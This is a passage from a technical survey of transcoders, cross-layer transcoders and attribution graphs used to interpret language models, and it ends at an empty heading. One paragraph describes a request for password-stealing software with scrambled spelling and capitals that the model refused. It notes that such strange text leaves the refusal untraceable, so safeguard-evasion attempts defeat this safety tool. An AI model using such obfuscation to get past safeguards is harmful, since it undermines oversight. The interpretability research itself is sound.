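All of these comparisons lack a correct dictionary to check against. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built one by training a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Each layer's output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known vectors. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 features, eight of them active per token.

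The transcoder's error was 0.01 of the variance, against 0.038 for the SAE. The researchers also matched each true output vector to the closest decoder vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. This is surprising, because the SAE has the easier task and the data fit its assumptions perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can rebuild MLP(x) from convenient directions that differ from the true ones, while a transcoder also has to predict from x when each direction is needed, which rules out many of the wrong directions.

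The test favors transcoders because the layer they had to imitate was wide and sparse, like a transcoder. To check for this, the researchers trained both transcoders and sparse autoencoders with 4 or 16 active features, and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka variants, so that the transcoder no longer had the same form as the layer. The transcoder still did better than the sparse autoencoder every time. But ordinary MLP layers are much denser, and even in this test the match was well below 1.

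### Single neurons as a rival

A transcoder can also be compared with the layer it replaces. When GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", it prefers years after 37. Dunefsky and colleagues kept the transcoder features whose activations varied most across 100 such prompts, set all the other features in that layer to zero, and measured how much of the preference remained. They did the same with neurons. Features did better than neurons when fewer than 24 were kept. Adding the 24th feature made performance fall sharply, because it raised the scores of all years about equally. A handful of features recovered most of the behaviour, although the transcoder never quite matched the original layer. The behaviour is also simple to explain in terms of these features, since each one fires on a range of years and promotes the years that follow.

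More recent work is more favourable to neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons at each token, around 50 of them, and passed their combined output through one trained linear correction. This reconstructed the MLP output much less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's next-token predictions closer to the original. They had trained the correction partly to keep those predictions close, which favours neurons in the comparison, but the result still suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct makes little difference to the model's behaviour.

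Many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons. The encoder vector of such a feature closely matches a neuron's input weights, and its decoder vector closely matches the same neuron's output weights. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the 1-billion-parameter model and 83% in the 27-billion-parameter one. In those layers, the transcoder keeps more of the MLP's own neurons as features than one might expect.

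Transcoders clearly add features for rare, specific combinations. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for transcoder features and neurons that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. In the text that activated each chosen unit most, the transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. Ordinary probing scores did not show this difference, because neurons scored very highly on them too.

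### What a transcoder covers

A transcoder describes how an MLP layer maps its input to what it adds to the residual stream. Matching this map does not prove that the transcoder uses the layer's own intermediate steps. Barez and colleagues conclude that SAEs are often enough for studying the residual stream, while transcoders are essential for analysing MLP layers.

A transcoder imitates only the MLP layer, so it leaves out attention and any information in the residual stream that the MLP layer doesn't use. Suppose layer 3 adds the information that a text is in French to the residual stream, and the MLP layer at layer 12 doesn't use it. A residual-stream SAE at layer 12 can still have a French feature, but such a feature wouldn't help a transcoder there imitate the MLP layer. A transcoder would therefore be a poor choice for checking everything the model represents at that point. Paulo and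 colleagues could not adapt SAEBench's unlearning tests to transcoders because those tests need features that contain all the information in the residual stream.

Adding the identity matrix to S turns a skip transcoder into a model of the whole residual stream, as Paulo and colleagues point out. The French direction then reaches the output, but through the linear path, so no feature represents it. In practice, skip transcoders may lose less information than this suggests. On sparse probing, they did about as well as SAEs and slightly better in later layers, although nothing in their training rewards keeping information that the layer ignores. Their absorption rates were also similar, so changing the target does not fix the problems caused by training for sparsity.

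## Cross-layer transcoders and graphs of a model's computation

With a transcoder at every layer, a researcher can trace a behaviour back through the whole model, but the trace is often long and repetitive. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer research model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct completion is "Denmark". One path in the trace had seven steps, and every step was a Copenhagen feature.

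### Why the same features keep reappearing

The residual stream carries information forward, so a dictionary at each later layer needs its own feature for the same information. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five layers. Two concepts are present at every layer, and a third, which the model computes from them, is present from the third layer on. Separate SAEs at each layer need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features. Most of the links between these features show only that a concept persists from one layer to the next.

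This should be less of a problem for transcoders, because they model only what the MLP layers add. But in many models the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, and each layer rescales the stream before using it, so information becomes fainter unless later layers amplify it. If several MLP layers amplify the same information, each layer's transcoder will learn a feature for that layer's contribution.

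### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues proposed the crosscoder, a single dictionary for the activation vectors of several layers. Let x(1), …, x(L) be the vectors for one token at L layers. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector for every layer, but only one activation:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ(1) · x(1) + … + eᵢ(L) · x(L) + bᵢ)

x̂(ℓ) = c(ℓ) + f₁d₁(ℓ) + … + fₙdₙ(ℓ)

Training minimises the squared error summed over the layers, plus a sparsity penalty that multiplies each activation by the total length of the feature's decoder vectors. A feature counts as the same at two layers if it fires on the same inputs, even if its direction changes. In the 18-layer model, directions drifted considerably but were much more stable than chance would predict. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs. At large budgets, however, it needed about twice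 as much training compute as the SAEs did to reach the same loss.

Many of these features had sizeable decoder vectors at most layers, which suggested that they spanned the model. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight middle layers of four language models. They added up the lengths of each feature's decoder vectors and divided the sum by the length of the longest one. This ratio is 1 for a feature confined to one layer and 8 for a feature whose vectors are equally long at all eight, and it averaged above 7. They then set each layer's input to zero in turn and measured how much the feature's activation changed. The same ratio, calculated from these changes, averaged only about 2.

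So a typical crosscoder feature depends on one or two layers, though a ratio near 2 can also come from one dominant layer and many weak ones. For example, if removing one layer changes the activation by 80% and removing each of the other seven changes it by 10%, the ratio is 1.9. Features that depended on a single layer tended to fire on surface patterns such as digits, and features that depended on many layers fired on things like US states or verbs of advocacy.

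Demou and colleagues changed the crosscoder by building the vectors for all layers from a shared set of factors and randomly hiding 5% of the layers' inputs during training. Together, these changes roughly doubled the ratio on Pythia-410M and raised the average F1 on six classification tasks from 47 to 68, compared with 65 for ordinary SAEs. But using the shared factors alone gave an average F1 of 74 without changing the ratio, so the better classification does not seem to come from features that span more layers.

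### The cross-layer transcoder

A crosscoder finds information that several layers share, but not how the MLP layers compute it. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) combines the crosscoder's several decoder vectors with the transcoder's target. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues trained, feature i of layer k has the activation

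fᵢ(k) = JumpReLU(eᵢ(k) · x(k))

and the prediction for the MLP output y(ℓ) of layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = sum of fᵢ(k) dᵢ(k→ℓ) over all features i of all layers k ≤ ℓ

The loss covers all layers at once:

loss = sum over ℓ of ‖y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)‖² + λ × sum over k and i of tanh(s × ‖dᵢ(k)‖ × fᵢ(k))

Here ‖dᵢ(k)‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all the feature's decoder vectors, and s is a constant that researchers choose. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very strong activation is penalized hardly more than a fairly strong one. The penalty therefore comes closer to counting active features than the L1 penalty does. A CLT reduced the Copenhagen chain to features at layer 1 that supply all later layers directly.

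A CLT has many more decoder parameters than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. A feature at the first of L layers needs L decoder vectors and a feature at the last needs one, so a CLT has L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices. For the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B that is 351, compared with 26 for per-layer transcoders. With two million features, an average of 13.5 decoder vectors per feature and 2,304 numbers per vector, the CLT has about 67 billion parameters, while the language model has fewer than three billion. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training this CLT on a billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and that training one for Gemma 2 9B, with five million features and three billion tokens, would take 3,844 hours. They still found CLTs at least as good as per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because a CLT needs fewer features in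 total.

A CLT also has to divide its active features among the layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. With exactly 10 active features per layer, the unexplained variance was 5 to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. They then pooled the features from all layers and kept the 360 with the largest total output for each token. Most of layers 10 to 22 got 12 to 14 active features, and the last layer got 0.9 on average. The average unexplained variance fell only from 27.6% to 27.1%, but it fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points in the hardest layers.

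Their JumpReLU version did much worse, with 32.2% unexplained at 452 active features and 41% of its features dead. A joint replication report by researchers from five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, instead found JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives for CLTs on GPT-2 when carefully tuned. Tuning may explain some of the disagreement.

### From the CLT to a graph

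Ameisen and colleagues start from a replacement model, which substitutes the CLT's predictions for every MLP output in the original model and leaves attention unchanged. They tested it on prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy cases. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features. With this CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of these prompts. An error at one layer alters the input to the next, so small errors can add up to a wrong answer.

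To study a prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the error term at every layer and token. They then add these error terms to the CLT's predictions and freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their recorded values. The result reproduces the original output exactly, but this doesn't show that the dictionary is good, because a useless dictionary with huge error terms would do the same. The exact match also holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out.

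The attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the active features at each token, the input tokens, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. An edge gives the direct contribution of one node to another. For a feature s at layer k and a feature t at a later layer m, at the same token, the part that travels along the residual stream is

fₛ × (dₛ(k→k) + dₛ(k→k+1) + … + dₛ(k→m−1)) · eₜ

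Suppose s is at layer 2 with an activation of 4, and t is at layer 5. If s's decoder vectors for layers 2, 3 and 4 have dot products of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.05 with t's encoder vector, s contributes 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 to t. Paths through attention add further terms, weighted by the frozen attention. The edges into a feature sum to its value before the JumpReLU. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

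Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is to prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total of the absolute values entering the same node. They multiply these shares along each path to the output and add up the products. The table shows this calculation for a graph with two features.

| Receiving node | Source | Edge | Share of the node's input | Source's influence on the output |
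|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Feature B | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Output | Error node 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Feature B | Feature A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Feature B | Error node 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Feature A | Input token | 1.5 | 1 | 0.375 |

By default, pruning keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. For one acronym prompt, pruning left 55 nodes at the default setting and 236 at a threshold of 95%.

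### An acronym traced

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital" at that word's token lead to features at the final token that promote an acronym with D in the first position. Features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A in the second position and G in the third. These letter features strengthen others that promote "DA" and then "DAG", which raise the score of the output. Features that respond to being inside an acronym, or to an N at the start of one, also contribute.

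A box usually stands for several features. For example, three features are active on "Digital", each for different cases and contexts of the word. The researchers grouped them because all three feed the same later nodes. They did this by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, although the model has to avoid repeating its N. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph leaves out.

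To test this account, they reversed the sign of each group's activations in the original model. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its letter. Reversing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" features, as the graph predicts. Reversing the one feature for A in second place had little effect on the output until they made the change five times as large. For these tests, they computed the altered MLP outputs in advance for a range of layers and held them fixed there. Adding the decoder vectors at each layer as the model ran could have counted the effect twice, because a change at layer 2 may already alter layer 3.

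### What a CLT gains and loses

Three measures describe how much of a graph consists of features and how long its paths are.

- The **replacement score** is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to input tokens and not to error nodes. In the small graph above it is 0.375.
- The **completeness score** gives partial credit. It is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged with more weight on the influential nodes. In the small graph it is about 0.71.
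- The **average path length** is the number of edges from an input token to the output, weighted by influence. The small graph has one such path, with three edges.

Ameisen and colleagues list these values beside example graphs for the 18-layer model, built with 10 million features of each kind:

| | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
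| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The two completeness scores are nearly equal, so at each step the CLT loses about as much influence to error nodes as the per-layer transcoders do, but its paths have fewer steps. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, about 60% is left after the CLT's 2.3 steps, and if each step keeps 78%, about 40% is left after the per-layer transcoders' 3.7 steps. This check is rough because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts, but the results are close to the reported replacement scores. Most of the CLT's higher replacement score may therefore come from its shorter paths, and a path can also be short because the CLT skips steps that the model takes.

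The largest CLT on the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error (the fraction of variance unexplained) of 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 of 30 million features active per token. So a dictionary can capture almost 90% of the variance at each layer on average and still lead to a different next token from the original model's half the time.

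Shabalin and Piotrowski group the replacement score with reconstruction error and treat both as separate from whether the replacement model can do the original's job by itself, which has to be tested by comparing the two models' predictions. An experiment in the joint report of Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath supports the distinction. The researchers further trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's. The KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' predictions differ, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

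### Checking the graphs by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues also compared whole graphs with the original model. On 20 prompts, they set each feature in the graph to zero in turn and recorded how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the observed change was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the effects in the same order.

Some of this agreement is probably built into the method. The researchers kept attention frozen during the interventions, so a direct edge is computed by fixed arithmetic on the two features' vectors, and changing the first feature is nearly certain to change the second as predicted. Indirect effects are more informative, such as whether weakening A also weakens C in the original model when A excites B and B excites C.

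A stricter test compared how the same change shifted activations at each later layer in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer after the change, the shifts in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over the following layers, and the sizes of the shifts diverged much more than their directions. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar problems. A graph is therefore a decent guide to effects a few layers away, but a long chain of edges needs its own experiments to confirm it.

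### Attention, the largest gap

Attribution graphs take attention as given, as the tracing method for per-layer transcoders did. They therefore don't explain why the model attended where it did, which is the whole question for some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. In the graph, the answer "B" comes from features on the letter B in the list of options. The graph doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

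Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. An attention head computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying their residual-stream vectors through a fixed matrix W. If SAEs rewrite both vectors as sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features, plus terms for biases and errors. A feature with activation fᵢ at the token that attends and one with activation gⱼ at the token it attends to contribute

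fᵢ × gⱼ × (dᵢ · Wdⱼ)

With activations of 2 and 3 and a fixed factor of 0.5, this pair adds 3 to the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. This shows which heads are worth examining.

In the multiple-choice example, the heads that carried "B" forward attended to tokens with an active "correct answer" feature. They tended to do this somewhat in any context, and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, and the changes in the model's answer supported this explanation. However, the explanation leaves out the competition between tokens. A token with a high score receives little attention if another token scores higher, and the method has no automatic way to find what kept the other tokens' scores low.

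The number of possible routes through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by placing a residual-stream SAE at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer. But the edges then pass through the original MLP layers again, so they can no longer be split simply into an activation and a fixed number.

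Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe a later replacement model for Qwen3-1.7B by the OpenMOSS group that combines transcoders with a sparse replacement for attention. Its graphs include attention features and show which pairs of features caused each one to attend where it did. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes a method that uses no sparse dictionary and instead looks for small, interpretable subspaces in which the features of the query and key tokens must align for one token to attend to the other.

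Another option is to change the language model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that most attention connections had no effect. After this training, it took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer attention heads to account for 90% of an average edge in a CLT graph. However, these simpler graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

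### Error nodes and inactive features

Error nodes matter most on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, scrambling the request's spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Refusal features were active at the start of the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This is a weakness in a safety tool, since attempts to get around safeguards often use strange text. The joint report of Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describes error nodes blocking important paths in many other graphs. Better training helps a little. Zhuo and colleagues report higher replacement and completeness scores for their CLT than for the other designs they tried, but it still leaves well over a third of the variance unexplained in the hardest middle layers.

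Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. It answers a question about Michael Jordan in large part because these features are off, but the graph doesn't show them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active on at least one of the two. This comparison works when a researcher already suspects which prompts to compare. The joint report still listed the search for important suppressive edges as an open problem.

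### Replications and open tools

The original CLTs are proprietary, so other groups had to train their own. The open library *circuit-tracer* builds graphs from existing transcoders, displays them, and lets users change feature values to test an explanation. It first supported per-layer transcoders for small Gemma and Llama models, and later added CLTs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, announced open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma. By the time of the 2025 joint report, Neuronpedia users had generated more than 7,000 graphs.

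Training has also become more accessible. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with 65,536 features at each of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours with eight H100s, and compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Zhuo and colleagues have released the weights of their CLT for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

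The joint report confirmed that CLTs generally give better graphs than per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama, even with equal numbers of parameters, but the difference was not dramatic. Skip transcoders, which did well in single-layer comparisons, reconstructed MLP outputs more accurately but generally had lower replacement scores at the same reconstruction error, perhaps because the linear path passes on errors from earlier layers.

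*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds CLT graphs that end in a probe's score rather than the next token, so they show which features made a concept detectable on a given prompt.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested a CLT on GPT-2's preference for later years in the war example from the previous section, a behaviour others had already studied neuron by neuron. The CLT had 589,824 features, 79 of them active per token, and its replacement model matched GPT-2's next token 59% of the time. The CLT revealed relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier work, but it gave a less clear account of the mechanism. The feature that contributed most to the answer "18" promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted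 even numbers after odd ones, and in other text it fired before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, with the starting year 1711, and averaging over many prompts might have removed some of the irrelevant features.

Graphs of addition also contain special cases like these, with separate features for particular combinations of digits. Other research, however, has found that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. The joint report suggests that transcoders "shatter" such geometric structures because their training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how the model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general.

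## Whether transcoders compute as the model does

A transcoder is trained to reproduce its MLP layer's outputs with few active features, but its loss doesn't measure whether it computes them the way the layer does. It might therefore match the layer on some inputs while using a different method that gives different outputs on others. For example, one program can add 57 and 39 by carrying digits, and another can look up the answer in a stored table of every pair of numbers below 100. The programs agree on all those pairs, so testing them there can't tell them apart, but they differ on 100 + 1, which isn't in the table.

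Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement uses the same intermediate steps as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with no error on its training text might have learned a different function, and could then fail badly on unusual text. Different steps can also give the same answers, as repeated addition and long multiplication do for whole numbers. A researcher who wants to know whether a model worked out an answer or recalled it therefore needs a replacement that matches the model's steps as well as its outputs.

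Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders, they underrated the risk that a transcoder computes differently from the model. An SAE describes what an activation vector contains. That description is valid if the features are readable and add up to the vector, though it may make the computation awkward to follow. A transcoder describes how a layer turns its input into its output, and this description can be false even if every feature is easy to name and the transcoder's output almost exactly matches the layer's.

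A transcoder for a single layer can differ only so much from the layer's own computation, because it has only one nonlinear step in which to reach the layer's output. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to match in memory after every operation, which would probably make them the same algorithm. The test with known answers in *Sparse Transformer* is also reassuring, since transcoders recovered the layer's true output vectors better than SAEs did. But even with one nonlinear step, a transcoder can compute the output differently from the layer.

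### Memorising a data point

Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each entry of its input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The layer has two neurons per entry, one for positive values and one for negative. In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data easily learns the layer's own solution.

Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that fires on p and outputs p. The features for positive values of the first three entries changed direction so that they no longer fired on p. The layer does not treat p specially, so the transcoder had memorised p although the layer had not.

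This lowers the sparsity penalty, because p activates three features in the layer's own solution and only one in the memorised solution. Simple weights, chosen here for illustration, show the consequences. Let the memorising feature be ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), with the output vector (1, 1, 1). Let the feature for positive values of the first entry be ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), with matching features for the second and third entries. The features for negative values are unchanged.

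| Input (first three entries) | Output of the layer | Output of the transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| (0, −0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.3) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |

Better weights would shrink the errors but could not remove them all. A ReLU feature that is exact whenever only one entry is non-zero cannot also stay off at p. Memorising p therefore reduces accuracy somewhat on other inputs, and is worthwhile only if p is common enough and the penalty strong enough. This fits Olah's experiments, in which the amount of memorisation depended on the product of frequency and penalty strength.

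Web text contains many passages that repeat word for word, such as software licences. Language models probably memorise some of them, and a transcoder feature that memorises the same passage then matches what the model does. The feature looks the same whether or not the model memorised the passage, so a researcher has to examine the original layer to find out.

### Matching local slopes

In the last row of the table, the first entry rises by 0.1 from its value at p. Only the first output of the layer rises, but all three outputs of the transcoder do. The Jacobian of a layer at a given input is the table of all such slopes, with one number for each pair of an input entry and an output entry. At p, the first three rows and columns are:

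| | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Effect of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer: y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer: y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer: y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Transcoder: y₁, y₂ and y₃ alike | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing slopes (Jacobians) works better than comparing weights. Reordering a ReLU layer's neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not the layer's output or its Jacobian. At a given input, the Jacobian is the sum of the products of each active neuron's output and input weights, so it reflects how the layer computes its output there.

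Olah therefore added the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the transcoder's loss. For an MLP layer with 2,560 inputs and outputs, each Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries per token, which would be far too expensive to compute in full. A cheaper way is to pick a random direction v and penalise

‖J(MLP)v − J(transcoder)v‖²

which, averaged over many random directions, is proportional to the full difference. In the absolute-value example this removed the memorising feature, although the features for the first three entries still pointed slightly the wrong way.

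A feature with large weights and a very negative bias can lower this loss artificially. It barely fires, so an L1 penalty hardly affects it, but it still contributes large slopes. A tanh penalty like the one used for CLTs reduces the problem. Superposition is a deeper difficulty. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for the concept and nine small ones caused by the sharing. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would have to reproduce the small components too, so it is unclear how closely a transcoder should match it. Olah offers the method as a preliminary idea, tested only on this toy problem.

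### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

A CLT has more freedom to go wrong, because a feature at an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a small network with hand-set weights. The network has two MLP layers and no attention, and it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

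Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

It outputs 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition and the correct steps are known.

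A CLT with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs with enough sparsity pressure, reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. It used only eight first-layer features, which acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false. Separate transcoders for each layer also reconstructed everything perfectly, but their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

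A graph built from this CLT would have arrows from the inputs to the answer and none from the intermediate results. It would imply that hiding e, f, g and h from the second layer makes no difference, but the network could not compute the answer without them.

A CLT's wrong account of the network's steps matters most if it leads to wrong predictions. A hand-built lookup feature shows how this could happen. The feature has the encoder vector (1, −1, 1, −1), a threshold of 3 and an output of a quarter of its activation. Among the 16 training inputs, it fires only on (1, −1, 1, −1), where it correctly outputs 1. At (0.5, −1, 1, −1), which is outside the training set, the network computes e = 0.5, g = 1 and i = 0.5, but the lookup feature outputs 0.875.

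### Why extra decoder vectors are nearly free

The CLT's sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the joint length is √N, so writing to nine layers triples the length instead of multiplying it by nine. The tanh function then flattens the increase further. With an activation of 1 and the scaling constant set to 1, the penalty is

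- tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 for a feature that writes to one layer
- tanh(3) ≈ 1.00 for a feature that writes to nine layers
- 9 × tanh(1) ≈ 6.85 for nine features that write to one layer each

A TopK cross-layer transcoder (CLT) limits how many features are active at once, but not how many decoder vectors each feature has. One early feature that writes the results of several steps therefore counts only once toward the limit, while using a separate feature for each step would count several times.

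The shortcut takes more features as the number of inputs grows, because a lookup table needs an entry for every case. Four binary inputs have 16 combinations, but forty have about a trillion. The researchers acknowledge that this growth may force a CLT to follow a large model's real steps more closely.

### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) collapse computations that span many layers into early features, more features should be active in early layers than in later ones. In a CLT for the smallest GPT-2, with 10,000 features per layer, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders, trained jointly on the same data, had similar numbers of active features at every layer.

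The researchers also built attribution graphs for several dozen prompts to Gemma-2-2B and added up the contributions to the top prediction, layer by layer. The total grew steadily with depth when they used per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers when they used a cross-layer transcoder.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because CLTs are supposed to move some features to earlier layers. When a model just repeats "Copenhagen" from layer to layer, a single early feature that supplies all the later layers is a fair summary. The two sets of Gemma transcoders also came from different projects, so other differences in training may have contributed. Not every CLT concentrates its active features in early layers, either. The one that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B had more active features than average in most of its middle layers.

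To tell a legitimate summary from a skipped step, researchers have to find out whether a later layer transforms what an earlier one wrote. The Copenhagen prompt may involve both a summary and a skipped step. In the graph from per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce one another over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the original model has these interactions.

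The most informative case is a standard software licence. Given "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B continues with "sell". The per-layer transcoders have features that promote any form of "sell" and features that promote present-tense verbs in lists of such verbs. These features suggest that the model combines general grammar with some memorised text. By contrast, the cross-layer transcoder's graph runs mostly from the tokens through its first two layers to the answer, which looks like pure recall.

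The verb features are not specific to the licence. They fired on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Weakening them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell" and had a similar effect in an invented licence. The researchers could not find a counterpart in the CLT.

The researchers admit that the CLT's account could still be right. One critic suggested that the CLT had simply missed a feature here, as any dictionary might. The researchers answered that the penalty makes such omissions likely, but that they need more cases to show it. They also could not explain why CLTs did poorly on memorised text, which should be the easiest kind for a lookup table. In my view, the verb experiments make it likely that this CLT left out something the model uses, but the claim that CLTs do so systematically rests mainly on the toy network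 and the argument about the penalty.

The missing step matters if the aim is to learn how this model computes the toy function, even though a single layer could compute it correctly. Attribution graphs are used for that purpose.

The researchers suggest penalising the length of each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to nine layers incurs nine times the penalty of writing to one. Someone who had tried this on Qwen3 models replied that it hardly changed the distribution of active features across layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, but a feature could still skip steps within those five layers.

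### Features that match single neurons

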